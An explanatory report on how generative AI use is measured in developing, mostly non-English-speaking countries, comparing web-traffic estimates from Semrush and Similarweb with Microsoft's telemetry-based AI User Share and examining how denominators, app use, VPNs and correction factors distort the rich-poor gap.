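# Measuring generative AI use and its effects in non-English-speaking developing countries

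## What is being counted, and in which countries

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or speech on request. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Google's Gemini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. Researchers know a fair amount about who uses these tools in the United States and Europe, but much less about poorer countries. In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the economist Indermit Gill writes that concrete evidence on AI's impact in those countries "has been scant".

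This report covers countries in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and comparable regions, where most people grow up speaking a language other than English. It examines how much people and firms there use generative AI, whether the usual statistics undercount that use, and how it affects work, schooling and incomes.

### The countries

"Developing country" has no agreed definition, so most statistics rely on four income groups that the World Bank revises every 1 July. The Bank divides a country's gross national income (GNI), which is everything its residents earn in a year, by its population, and converts the result to US dollars in a way that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the thresholds in force until June 2027. A country counts as low-income if its GNI per person was $1,175 or less in 2025, as lower-middle-income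 up to $4,635, as upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and as high-income above that. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is low-income; India, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income; and Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand are upper-middle-income.

Averages for "low-income countries" are easy to overinterpret because they cover few economies. Only 11% of economies are still low-income, down from 30% in 1987, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The averages therefore exclude Kenya, Nigeria and every large country in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

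Countries also move between income groups. In July 2026, Viet Nam and the Philippines moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income, together with Jordan, Sri Lanka and Micronesia. Earlier studies include more than 200 million Vietnamese and Filipinos in the lower-middle group. When countries that large move, the averages of both groups change even if AI use in those countries stays the same. Some moves result more from revised statistics than from growth. Jordan's statistics office found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a new census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person.

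### The languages

A language model learns from text, so its skill in a language depends heavily on how much text exists in that language. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. About 5% of the world's people speak English as their first language.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, sorts languages into three classes by their digital presence and their representation in existing models. High-resource languages, such as Spanish, Portuguese and French, rank high on both, although Spanish and French each have only about a tenth as much web text as English. Most of Latin America is therefore fairly well served, with exceptions such as Guarani speakers in Paraguay. Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai,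 Hindi and Bengali are mid-resource languages, which models handle reasonably well but with more mistakes. Low-resource languages, the great majority of the world's 7,000 or so, have very little digital text or none. One example is Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. Swahili, the common language of much of East Africa, has far less text online than Indonesian, Vietnamese or Thai.

The classes work less well for countries where people speak a different language at home from the one used in government and school. English is an official language in Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines, and French is one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Chad, but few people in these countries speak either language at home. An accountant in Nairobi can ask ChatGPT a question in English and get as good an answer as someone in London, but a farmer who left school early may not know enough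 English to do the same.

Labels for whole countries hide that difference. Misra and colleagues classified each country by a single dominant language, which an AI model picked from the CIA's *World Factbook*. This put Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the "high-resource" class with France, but Côte d'Ivoire, whose official language is also French, in the "low-resource" class. The researchers acknowledge that mapping languages onto countries is hard because many people speak several languages, data on second languages are incomplete, and low literacy can exclude people even where the official language has plenty of text. These problems affect any result based on the country labels, including estimates of whether language limits AI use.

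### Access, use, intensity and effect

Headlines about AI in developing countries tend to conflate four questions: whether people can access the tools, whether they have used them within a stated period, how much they use them, and what difference that use makes.

Access is a poor guide to use. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, estimates that 96% of the world's population lives within range of a mobile internet signal, but 3.1 billion of these people do not use mobile internet (GSMA, 2025). A chatbot that is free and legal in a country may likewise have very few users there.

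The use rate is the share of a population that used generative AI within a given period. It means little unless the population and the period are both stated. For example, "ten percent of Kenyans use AI" could refer to all Kenyans or only to those with an internet connection, and to daily users or people who have tried it once.

Intensity is how much each user uses the tools, such as the number of visits or messages per user. Published figures often combine it with the use rate. Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025 high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries. The share of internet users who use ChatGPT could be 50 times as high, with the same number of visits each, or ten times as high, with five times as many visits each. Visits per internet user would be the same in both cases. Total traffic is even less informative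 about the use rate because it also depends on population. The World Bank opens its main messages on AI by reporting that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Those countries have roughly three-quarters of the world's people, so they had fewer visits per person than the rest of the world.

Counting users cannot show how generative AI affects work, schooling or income. A shopkeeper who consults a chatbot every day may earn more as a result, or may lose money on bad advice. Exposure, the degree to which generative AI could do or aid the tasks in a job, cannot show these effects either, because it is the same whether or not anyone in that job has ever used a chatbot.

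### One number of users, several rates

The choice of denominator can change the apparent gap between rich and poor countries more than any real difference in behaviour does. Suppose a poor country has 10 million people. Its population is young, so only 5.5 million are of working age (15 to 64). It has 3.2 million internet users, and 550,000 people used a generative AI tool in the past month. Suppose a rich country of the same size has 6.5 million people of working age, 9.3 million internet users and 2.6 million AI users.

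| AI users in the past month, as a share of | Poor country | Rich country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 5.5% | 26% | 4.7 |
| Working-age population | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Internet users | 17% | 28% | 1.6 |

All three rows are correct. The first best shows how far the tools have reached into a society. The last is better for showing what people do once they are online. The two countries look fairly alike in that row, so most of the gap in the first row comes from the gap in internet access. In the middle row, schoolchildren under 15 may be counted among the users but are excluded from the denominator.

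The period over which use is counted matters as much. Suppose that 900,000 people in the poor country have tried a chatbot at least once. That is 28% of its internet users, the same as the rich country's figure for use in the past month. A reader who overlooked the difference in period could conclude that the poor country had caught up.

In real countries the denominators are estimates, and they change. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet (ITU 2025). A year later its estimate was 32% (ITU 2026). Much of that increase is probably revision, since ITU re-estimates past years whenever it gets better data. The imaginary poor country's 550,000 AI users would be 24% of its internet users if 23% of its people were online, but only 17% if 32% were. Similarly, Togo's census cut the country's population figure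 by 11.7%, which raises any rate per head by about 13% even if the number of users stays the same.

### What a person needs in order to use it

The first requirement is electricity, which less than half the population of low-income countries had in 2023, compared with nearly everyone in upper-middle- and high-income countries, according to the World Bank. A home without a grid connection may still be able to charge a phone. *Tracking SDG 7* (2026), ESMAP's yearly review of progress on energy, estimates that some 449 million people relied on small off-grid solar systems in 2024. According to ESMAP, 655 million people had no electricity at all that year, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Even where there is a supply, about three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report outages, as do half of those in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

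The next requirement is an internet connection, and network coverage is now a smaller obstacle than everything else that keeps people offline. ITU estimates that 97% of people worldwide live within reach of at least a 3G network. In low-income countries, 32% of people are online, compared with 93% in high-income countries.

In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, and many of those phones are basic models that only make calls and send texts. In Africa, only 24% of the population owned a smartphone in 2024, according to industry figures in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. An entry-level smartphone cost about $39 in sub-Saharan Africa, or 26% of monthly economic output per person. According to the World Bank, a typical smartphone costs about 60% of monthly income in low-income countries, compared with 4% in high-income countries. Women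 in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

Phone owners also have to pay for data. Mahler and colleagues calculate that in low-income countries a mobile package of 5 gigabytes (GB) a month costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget. Food takes about 60% of household spending there, and the package would take nearly half of what is left, which also has to cover medicine, school costs and clothes.

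Other figures for the price of data look much lower, again because of the denominator. ITU puts the median price of a mobile data package in the least developed countries, a United Nations list that overlaps with the low-income group, at 6.1% of GNI per person. GNI includes company profits and government revenue, which families can't spend on data, so the household figure better reflects the burden on a family. The World Bank's figure of 29% of average monthly income, also for 5 GB in low-income countries, is for fixed-line broadband and doesn't apply to phones. The usual affordability target is 2% of GNI per person. In 2025 only about four in ten low- and middle-income economies met it for either mobile or fixed broadband, according to ITU's *Affordability of ICT services* (2025).

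ITU (2025) found that where mobile data are expensive, fewer people are online and those who are use less. Average traffic per mobile broadband subscription is 3.4 GB a month in low-income countries and 20 GB in high-income ones. A small data allowance still permits typed chatbot use, which needs very little data, but it discourages uploading photographs, making images or talking aloud to an assistant at length.

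A lack of skills may limit use more than anything else. Mahler and colleagues cite an estimate that under 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email, web search and online payments in 2023. Far more than 5% were online, so most internet users there must have been doing other things, most likely chatting with friends. Typing to a chatbot also requires being able to read a language that the model handles well. The World Bank reports that more than 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text in 2022.

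### Phones and messaging apps

Mobile networks provided 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024 and are often the only way of getting online, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). A student in Jakarta or Lagos is therefore much more likely to encounter generative AI on a phone than on a laptop, and may well do so inside a messaging app. The student already has WhatsApp installed and an account set up. The app works on a weak connection and carries voice notes, which helps people who would rather speak than type. In many countries, operators sell cheap bundles that cover messaging but not the open web. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has built its own AI assistant into the app.

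A basic phone can be enough to use generative AI. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, reaches pupils by text message, and the World Bank recommends giving advice by voice call to people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone.

This matters because the most widely quoted statistics come from other sources. Some analysts count visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft bases its AI User Share, an estimate of the proportion of working-age people who use generative AI, on data that Windows computers send back. Neither source would record a woman in Mombasa using the assistant in WhatsApp on her phone to word a job application.

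## Estimates from website visits

Only OpenAI knows exactly how many people visit ChatGPT's website, but several analytics firms sell estimates for it and most other large websites, usually to marketers tracking competitors. Economists have also used these estimates to compare AI use in rich and poor countries, because the estimates cover nearly every country every month, which no survey does.

### From a sample of browsing to a national figure

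World Bank researchers use data from Semrush, a firm that estimates web traffic from clickstream data, which are anonymous records of the web pages people open. Semrush gets these records from hundreds of suppliers and says its panel includes more than 200 million people in over 190 countries. It removes records that look wrong and drops people who are barely active, because someone who goes online once a month will probably visit only the most popular sites. A machine-learning model then scales up the remaining records to estimate the traffic from everyone online.

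The model's two main outputs are visits and unique visitors. A visit is a period of activity on a site, which typically ends after 30 minutes without a click. The number of unique visitors is closer to a count of devices than of people, because the firms can't always tell when a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. Semrush works out a visitor's country from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

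The model is secret, but its estimates, like those from any sample, depend on who happens to be in the panel. If the panel includes 3,200 of the 3.2 million internet users in the imaginary poor country, each stands for 1,000 people. If 22 of them opened ChatGPT in April, the estimate is 22,000 users, or 0.7% of internet users. Chance alone could easily have made the count 13 or 31, for a rate of 0.4% or 1.0%. Even that range is right only if the 3,200 are typical of everyone online.

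Independent tests of these firms' estimates are rare. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared Similarweb, a rival of Semrush, with Google Analytics, which counts visits through code on the website itself. Across 86 websites, the paper reports that Similarweb's figures were on average 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors, but the totals it prints imply larger shortfalls of 38% and 47%. The two services still agreed closely on which sites had more traffic, with correlations above 0.95.

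That result supports comparisons between sites, such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia, more strongly than comparisons between countries, such as Kenya and Germany. The test used each site's worldwide total and did not check how Similarweb divides that total between countries.

### The World Bank's series

Liu and Wang (2024), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, were probably the first to apply such data to generative AI across countries. They tracked the 40 most visited websites devoted to generative AI to March 2024, excluding sites such as Bing that merely include AI features. A sequel with the same title (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) tracked 60 tools to May 2025. Most of its results by country are for ChatGPT alone, which received 77% of visits to the 60 tools in April 2025.

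When ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, more than 70% of its visits came from the United States. A month later the American share was 25%. Within six months, middle-income countries together received more visits than high-income countries, and in March 2024 they accounted for about half of all visits. India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia ranked second to fifth in the world. By April 2025 the middle-income share had fallen to just over 40%.

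Most of that fall comes from a revision of the data. Semrush occasionally changes its model and recalculates past months. When Liu and colleagues downloaded the whole series again in June 2025, the middle-income share was about 44% for April 2024, whereas the first paper had reported half for March 2024. The share then fell by roughly another three percentage points over the following year. This was a real change, as visits from middle-income countries doubled but visits from high-income countries grew slightly faster. The revision also lowered the estimated number of monthly ChatGPT users, from about 500 million in the first paper to 391 million for April 2024 in the new series.

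Liu and colleagues then divided ChatGPT's estimated monthly users by the number of internet users in each income group.

| Income group | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2024 | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits per ChatGPT user, April 2025 | Visits per internet user, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
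| Lower-middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Low | 0.3% | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

ChatGPT users in the first three groups visit the site about equally often, so nearly all of the gap in visits per internet user comes from differences in the share of internet users who use it.

Low-income countries have very few users, but each visits more often than users in richer countries. Liu and colleagues suggest that only highly motivated people, such as students and freelancers, overcome the cost and poor connections, and that ChatGPT replaces tutors and textbooks they can't afford. Some may also ask questions for friends who are offline. Alternatively, several people sharing one computer may be counted as one heavy user.

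The table's figures work out to about 23 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income countries. Mahler and colleagues report a ratio of nearly 50, using the same Semrush data from one month later. A month's growth can't explain the difference, though a different way of averaging countries might. The low-income figure is so small that minor choices about method can double the ratio.

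### Why India has many visits and a low use rate

The World Bank's blog post on the first paper, *Who on earth is using generative AI?*, describes middle-income countries as "dominating the landscape". A country can rank near the top for traffic even when few of its people use the tool, as in India.

In April 2025, ChatGPT received 365 million visits from India, 8.2% of the world total and more than from any country except the United States. But India has 18.5% of the world's people, so its visits per person were less than half the world average. If each user in India made 8.2 visits, the average for lower-middle-income countries, India had about 44 million users, or roughly 3% of its population. The United States had 93 million users, about 27% of its population.

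China distorts the averages in the opposite direction. It has 18.1% of the world's people but made only 1.1% of visits to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer there. Chinese people use local chatbots, which Semrush measures badly because it has little data on Baidu, China's main search engine. Semrush recorded 1.5 million visits to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2024, while Baidu claimed more than 200 million users the following month.

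All of this pulls down the upper-middle-income rate. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the group has about 2.2 billion internet users, of whom at least 1.1 billion are Chinese. Excluding China, which leaves countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, would raise the group's use rate for April 2025 from 5.8% to about 11%. The rate in high-income countries would then be about twice the group's rate instead of four times. The 11% average is more useful for most readers interested in Latin America or Southeast Asia.

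Comparing each country's share of ChatGPT's traffic with its share of Google's should partly cancel out errors in the panel's coverage, because a panel with too few Indians should undercount their visits to both sites. In April 2025, India had 8.2% of ChatGPT's traffic and 4.9% of Google's. Pakistan, the Philippines and Viet Nam also had larger shares of ChatGPT's traffic than of Google's. The United States had a smaller share of ChatGPT's traffic (17.0%) than of Google's (21.5%), and the gap was proportionally larger for Japan (2.6% and 6.5%). So although few people in South Asia use ChatGPT, internet users there seem to use it at least as much, relative to web search, as those in rich countries do.

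### Income and the exceptions

Liu and Wang also used a regression to estimate how visits vary with one characteristic of a country while holding others constant. It covered 178 economies, excluding China, from April 2023 to March 2024. Among countries with the same population, share of people online and share of young adults, one with 10% higher GDP per person had about 5% more visits to ChatGPT. The figure for Google was almost the same, so ChatGPT was no more concentrated in rich countries than Google was.

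The link with income disappeared when Liu and Wang controlled for broadband quality, the importance of services and trade, literacy, English and digital skills. This suggests that income matters because it comes with these other things. But figures for digital skills existed for only 91 countries, and Liu and Wang predicted the rest from GDP per person and population, so their regression can't cleanly separate skills from income.

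In the second paper, Liu and colleagues found that a country with 10% higher GDP per person had about a 6% larger increase in ChatGPT visits per head between April 2024 and April 2025. They take this as a sign of a widening divide, but they measured the absolute increase in visits, not the percentage growth. If visits per head rise from 2 to 4 in one country and from 0.2 to 0.4 in another, both have doubled, but the first country's increase is ten times as large. They also contrast ChatGPT with Google, whose growth depended much less on income, but this contrast means little because they used percentage growth for Google.

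The use rates in the table are better evidence. They rose by 41% in high-income countries, 38% in upper-middle-income countries and 19% in lower-middle-income countries, so the lower-middle group fell further behind. Part of the reason is that the rates are shares of internet users, and the estimated number of internet users in that group rose by about 15%. Its number of ChatGPT users rose by 37%, nearly as fast as in high-income countries. In low-income countries the rate more than doubled, from almost nothing.

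Some countries use generative AI much more or much less than their income would predict. In March 2024 the Philippines had 1.18 visits per internet user, more than the typical high-income country (0.91) and seven times as many as the typical lower-middle-income country. It produced almost a fifth as much generative AI traffic as the United States, though its GDP was only 1.4% as large. Liu and Wang attribute this to the country's large outsourcing industry, whose workers handle calls, accounts and software for foreign companies.

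The Philippines did not keep its lead. Visits from the Philippines rose by only 19% in the year to April 2025, while the world total more than doubled. Visits from Viet Nam, where English has no official status, more than tripled, from 30 million to 106 million a month, and visits from Thailand more than quadrupled. A ranking from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to which developing countries use ChatGPT most.

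### The OECD.AI measure

OECD.AI is the AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* describes a monthly measure based on Similarweb's data, from February 2024 to March 2026. The measure is the number of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, without double-counting people who visit more than one, divided by the total population.

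The average use rate across the countries covered rose from 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. The rate more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye during 2025, and rose from 36% to 63% in Singapore. Over half of people aged 25 to 34 used one of the three chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. Men were more likely than women to use the chatbots in most countries, but the reverse was true in Colombia and Mexico.

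These averages describe mainly rich countries. The 37 countries include India, Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina, but none in Africa, and Singapore is the only one in Southeast Asia. OECD.AI had to drop Senegal because Similarweb had too little data on it. Sparse data is also a concern for the World Bank's series, which includes low-income countries with far fewer people online than Senegal. That series relies on Semrush, which has a different panel from Similarweb but probably also has little data on countries such as Chad.

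OECD.AI's figures correlate fairly well with Microsoft's estimates and with a European household survey, again mostly for rich countries. The two traffic firms agree less well on some basic facts. According to Liu and colleagues, 75% of Singapore's internet users visited ChatGPT in April 2025. OECD.AI's rate for all three chatbots was less than half that in January 2025 and still lower a year later, although nearly everyone in Singapore is online. Figures for the length of visits deserve very little trust, since the average visit to ChatGPT lasted about 15 minutes in Semrush's data for April 2025, whereas OECD.AI reports four and a half to five and a half minutes for chatbots.

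The firms agree more closely on large countries' shares of traffic. In the Similarweb data reported in AIgazine's *US drives 16.46% of global AI chatbot traffic*, India accounts for 9.0% of visits to generative AI sites, Brazil for 4.6% and Indonesia for 3.4%. Semrush's shares of chatbot traffic for April 2025 are 8.0%, 4.9% and 2.5% respectively. Liu and Wang also compared Semrush's data with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and found that the two rose and fell together. This supports Semrush's trends but can't confirm its traffic levels.

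### Which way the errors push

Website counts miss much of what people do in phone apps, which is their most serious fault for developing countries. OECD.AI excludes app users, while Semrush includes app traffic only where it can observe it. These omissions lower measured use everywhere, and probably most in countries where people go online mainly by phone. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that India accounted for 16% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps that year, about twice its share of visits to ChatGPT's website. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because many people try an app once and forget it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that website visits understate India's share of use.

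The lack of app data may also have misled Liu and Wang about how people use ChatGPT. Less than half of its traffic came from mobile devices, compared with over 80% for Google and YouTube, and they inferred from this that people use it mainly for work or study. But leaving out the phone app would also lower the mobile share. Their other evidence, a drop in traffic of about 40% at weekends, is more convincing.

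Website visits capture even less of the use of assistants inside other apps. For example, the 12.9 million visits to Meta AI's website in April 2025 exclude its use in WhatsApp. The counts also miss companies that build AI models into their own software. Such companies are probably more common in rich countries, so this omission makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Counting devices instead of people widens the estimated gap in use between rich and poor countries. An office worker in Toronto who uses ChatGPT on a laptop, a phone and a tablet may count as three users, which raises the estimated use rate in rich countries. Four students in Lilongwe who share a library computer may count as one user, which lowers the estimate in poor countries.

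A virtual private network (VPN) can send a person's traffic through a server in another country, and Semrush then assigns the visit to that country. This understates use in places where people need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, such as China, and overstates it where the servers are. A few million extra visits barely change the figure for the United States but can greatly inflate the figure for a small territory. In March 2024, the British Virgin Islands ranked third in the world for ChatGPT visits per working-age person, and Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, ranked just above Switzerland. VPN servers may also explain part of Singapore's high rate. Similarweb says it does not use IP data, which could be one reason its figure for Singapore is lower.

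Estimates for small countries are unstable even without VPNs. Liu and Wang cited Estonia as a high-income country with unusually heavy use, at 2.1 visits per internet user in March 2024. In the revised series, its figure for April 2024 is 1.1.

Small samples in poor countries add noise, and it is hard to say whether they raise or lower the average. Dropping people who are barely active probably makes use look too high, since they are unlikely to use chatbots. Use would probably also look too high if the panel includes mainly people with good devices and connections. The low-income rate of 0.7% could therefore be too high for these reasons, or too low because of apps and shared devices.

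For lower-middle-income countries, the omission of app use probably outweighs the other sources of error. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to The Mainstream's *India emerges as the largest market for generative AI app downloads* (2026). Semrush's data for April 2025 imply about 100 million monthly users in all lower-middle-income countries combined. Ten months of rapid growth accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

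### Traffic since mid-2025

Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website have kept growing, from an estimated 4.46 billion in April 2025 (Semrush) to 5.35 billion in February 2026 (Similarweb, cited in The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*). The two figures come from different firms, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

Estimates based only on visits to ChatGPT now miss more generative AI users than they did in 2025. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. The effect on the estimated gap in use between rich and poor countries depends on where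 Gemini has gained most. Gemini may well have gained more in developing countries, because Google also makes Android, the system on most phones there.

Website visits may also be a better measure of AI use in some developing countries than in others. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) finds that people worldwide spent almost 5% less time on websites in 2025, partly because apps drew more of their attention. India and Viet Nam were the only major markets where both visits and time spent grew. Web traffic was roughly flat in Brazil and Indonesia, so counting website visits there could miss a growing part of AI use.

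These newer figures are mostly each chatbot's share of traffic, not use rates by income group. For those rates, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* still relies on the data that Liu and colleagues downloaded in June 2025, according to the World Bank's replication files. Other researchers can't easily check or update the series because Semrush's licence prevents the World Bank from releasing the underlying data.

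## Microsoft's estimates from Windows computers

Unless the user opts out, Windows computers send Microsoft data on how people use them (telemetry), so the company does not need to buy browsing records. Its AI for Good Lab uses this telemetry to estimate AI User Share, the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives estimates for 147 economies, including 41 in sub-Saharan Africa, where OECD.AI covers no country. Misra also led the separate paper that sorted countries by language.

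But the telemetry comes mainly from computers, and people in most developing countries go online mainly by phone. Microsoft therefore infers a whole country's AI use from a minority of its internet users. Its corrections can affect the estimate more than the telemetry does.

### From Windows users to a national rate

The estimates start from the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. A single visit is apparently enough to count as using AI. Misra and colleagues leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. The 90 minutes seem to refer to general use of the computer, since the aim is to remove infrequent users, who are unlikely to use a chatbot on their computers and would pull the rate down. The method then applies the resulting higher rate to all active computers, including the rarely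 used ones.

The next correction is for countries where few users share their data. If the proportion who share is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's AI rate with the global one. The fewer people share, the more weight the global rate gets. Suppose 60% of users worldwide share their data and 20% use AI, while in one country only 30% share and 40% use AI. The country's own rate gets half the weight, so the estimate is 30%. People opt out most in parts of Europe, so this step probably lowers the figures for some rich countries with heavy use. If anything, it makes the gap between rich and poor countries look smaller.

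Next comes the device factor, which stands for the share of working-age people who have a computer or tablet. Microsoft counts the active Windows devices in a country, divides by Windows' share of the market to allow for Macs and other machines, and divides again by the working-age population. Misra and colleagues then rescale the result:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's devices per person − lowest country's) ÷ (90th percentile − lowest country's)

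The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.

Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users use AI and the country's device factor is 0.3. Multiplying the two gives 6%, the estimated share of working-age people who use AI on a computer. Suppose also that data from the analytics firm StatCounter show 1.5 times as much web traffic from phones as from computers there. The method then adds 1.5 × 6%, or 9%, for AI use on phones.

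Some people use AI on both computers and phones. Misra and colleagues assume that the two habits are unrelated, which would put 6% × 9%, or about 0.5%, of people in both groups. Counting these people only once gives a total of about 14.5%. The real overlap is almost certainly larger, because people who use ChatGPT on a computer tend to use it on their phones as well. Misra and colleagues expect this to cause only a slight overestimate, but if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 9%.

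### The cap and the floor

If the ratio of phone to computer traffic were 4, as it might be in a country where most people own only a phone, phones would add 24%, and the total after overlap would be about 28.6%. But Misra and colleagues use the regional average when a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times that average. With a regional average of 2, they would replace any ratio above 3.6, including this one, with 2.

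| Actual ratio of phone to computer traffic | Ratio used | AI use on computers | AI use on phones | Total after overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 14.5% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 6% | 21% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 6% | 12% | 17.3% |

The country in the last row relies on phones the most, yet its estimate is a third lower than the one above it. The cap limits the effect of outliers in StatCounter's data, but it also lowers the estimates for countries where people really do rely mostly on phones. It doesn't cause this problem where phones dominate a whole region, because the regional average is then high too.

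Even without the cap, the ratio is a doubtful guide to AI use. It compares traffic, and someone who scrolls on a phone for hours a day creates a lot of traffic but is only one potential AI user. By using the ratio, Microsoft also assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their other browsing. Semrush's data suggest that they don't, since mobile devices accounted for a much smaller share of ChatGPT's website traffic than of Google's. Microsoft may therefore be adding too much for phones, although Semrush misses much of the use of ChatGPT's phone app.

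The floor of 0.1, by contrast, can raise an estimate. Suppose the country with the fewest computers has one for every 100 people of working age. The method treats it as if it had ten. If 20% of its Windows users use AI and the phone ratio is 1.5, the estimate is 4.9%, compared with 0.5% without the floor.

Misra and colleagues added the floor because estimates for such countries would otherwise be "unrealistically low". This is reasonable, since people without a computer may use AI on a phone or at an internet café. But they chose the value of 0.1, and a floor of 0.05 would have roughly halved the estimate. Many poor countries have few computers and rely heavily on phones, so the floor may raise their estimates while the cap lowers them. The published tables give only the final figures, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

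### Results by country

Misra and colleagues estimate that 15% of the world's working-age population was using generative AI by mid-2025. Most of their figures are averages over more than half a year of data, starting in late 2024. The rate was 27% in North America and 22% in Europe and Central Asia, but below 13% in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates, at 59% each.

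Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) updates the series. The last column below divides each country's mid-2025 rate by the share of its people who use the internet.

| Country | Working-age people using AI, first half of 2025 | Working-age people using AI, first quarter of 2026 | Microsoft's estimate for the connected population, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
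| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 28% |
| Viet Nam | 21.2% | 26.5% | 25% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Philippines | 17.1% | 20.1% | 20% |
| Mexico | 16.7% | 20.1% | 20% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 20% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | 16% |
| Zambia | 11.7% | 13.1% | 34% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 11.4% | 33% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% | 10% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 22% |

In *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, Whitehead (2026) points out that Kenya's 8.7% is far below the 97.5% of online adults who said in a survey that they had used AI in the past month.

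The estimates follow income closely. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by AI User Share and by GDP per person, where 1 would mean an identical order. The method itself produces part of this correlation, because rich countries have more computers and would tend to rank higher even if computer users behaved the same way everywhere. For example, if 20% of Windows users use AI and the phone ratio is 1.5, the estimate is 44% for a country with a device factor of 1 and 4.9% for a country with a factor of 0.1. A lack of computers does limit AI use, but less where people can use phones instead.

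Microsoft's data show a much smaller gap between some rich and poor countries than data on website visits do. Semrush's figures for April 2025 imply that about 27% of Americans and 3% of Indians used ChatGPT, a ratio of nine to one. Microsoft's rates for the first half of 2025 are 26.3% and 14.2%, a ratio of less than two to one. The two sources cover slightly different populations and services, but that can't explain much of the difference. India has nearly a billion people of working age, so Microsoft's rate implies about 140 million AI users there, three times as many as Semrush's figures imply for ChatGPT.

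In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive claimed that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India, which fits Microsoft's figure better. This suggests that, for India, even a crude adjustment for phones gets closer to the truth than leaving most phone use out. It doesn't show that Microsoft's method is sound, because errors in the device factor and the phone ratio could cancel out.

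### The gap between North and South

Microsoft also publishes averages for the Global North (rich industrialised countries) and the Global South (developing countries). *Global AI Adoption in 2025* covers both halves of 2025. Microsoft released the latest edition, for the second quarter of 2026, on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last row shows figures from that edition, as reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). All the rates are shares of the working-age population.

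| Period | North | South | World | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

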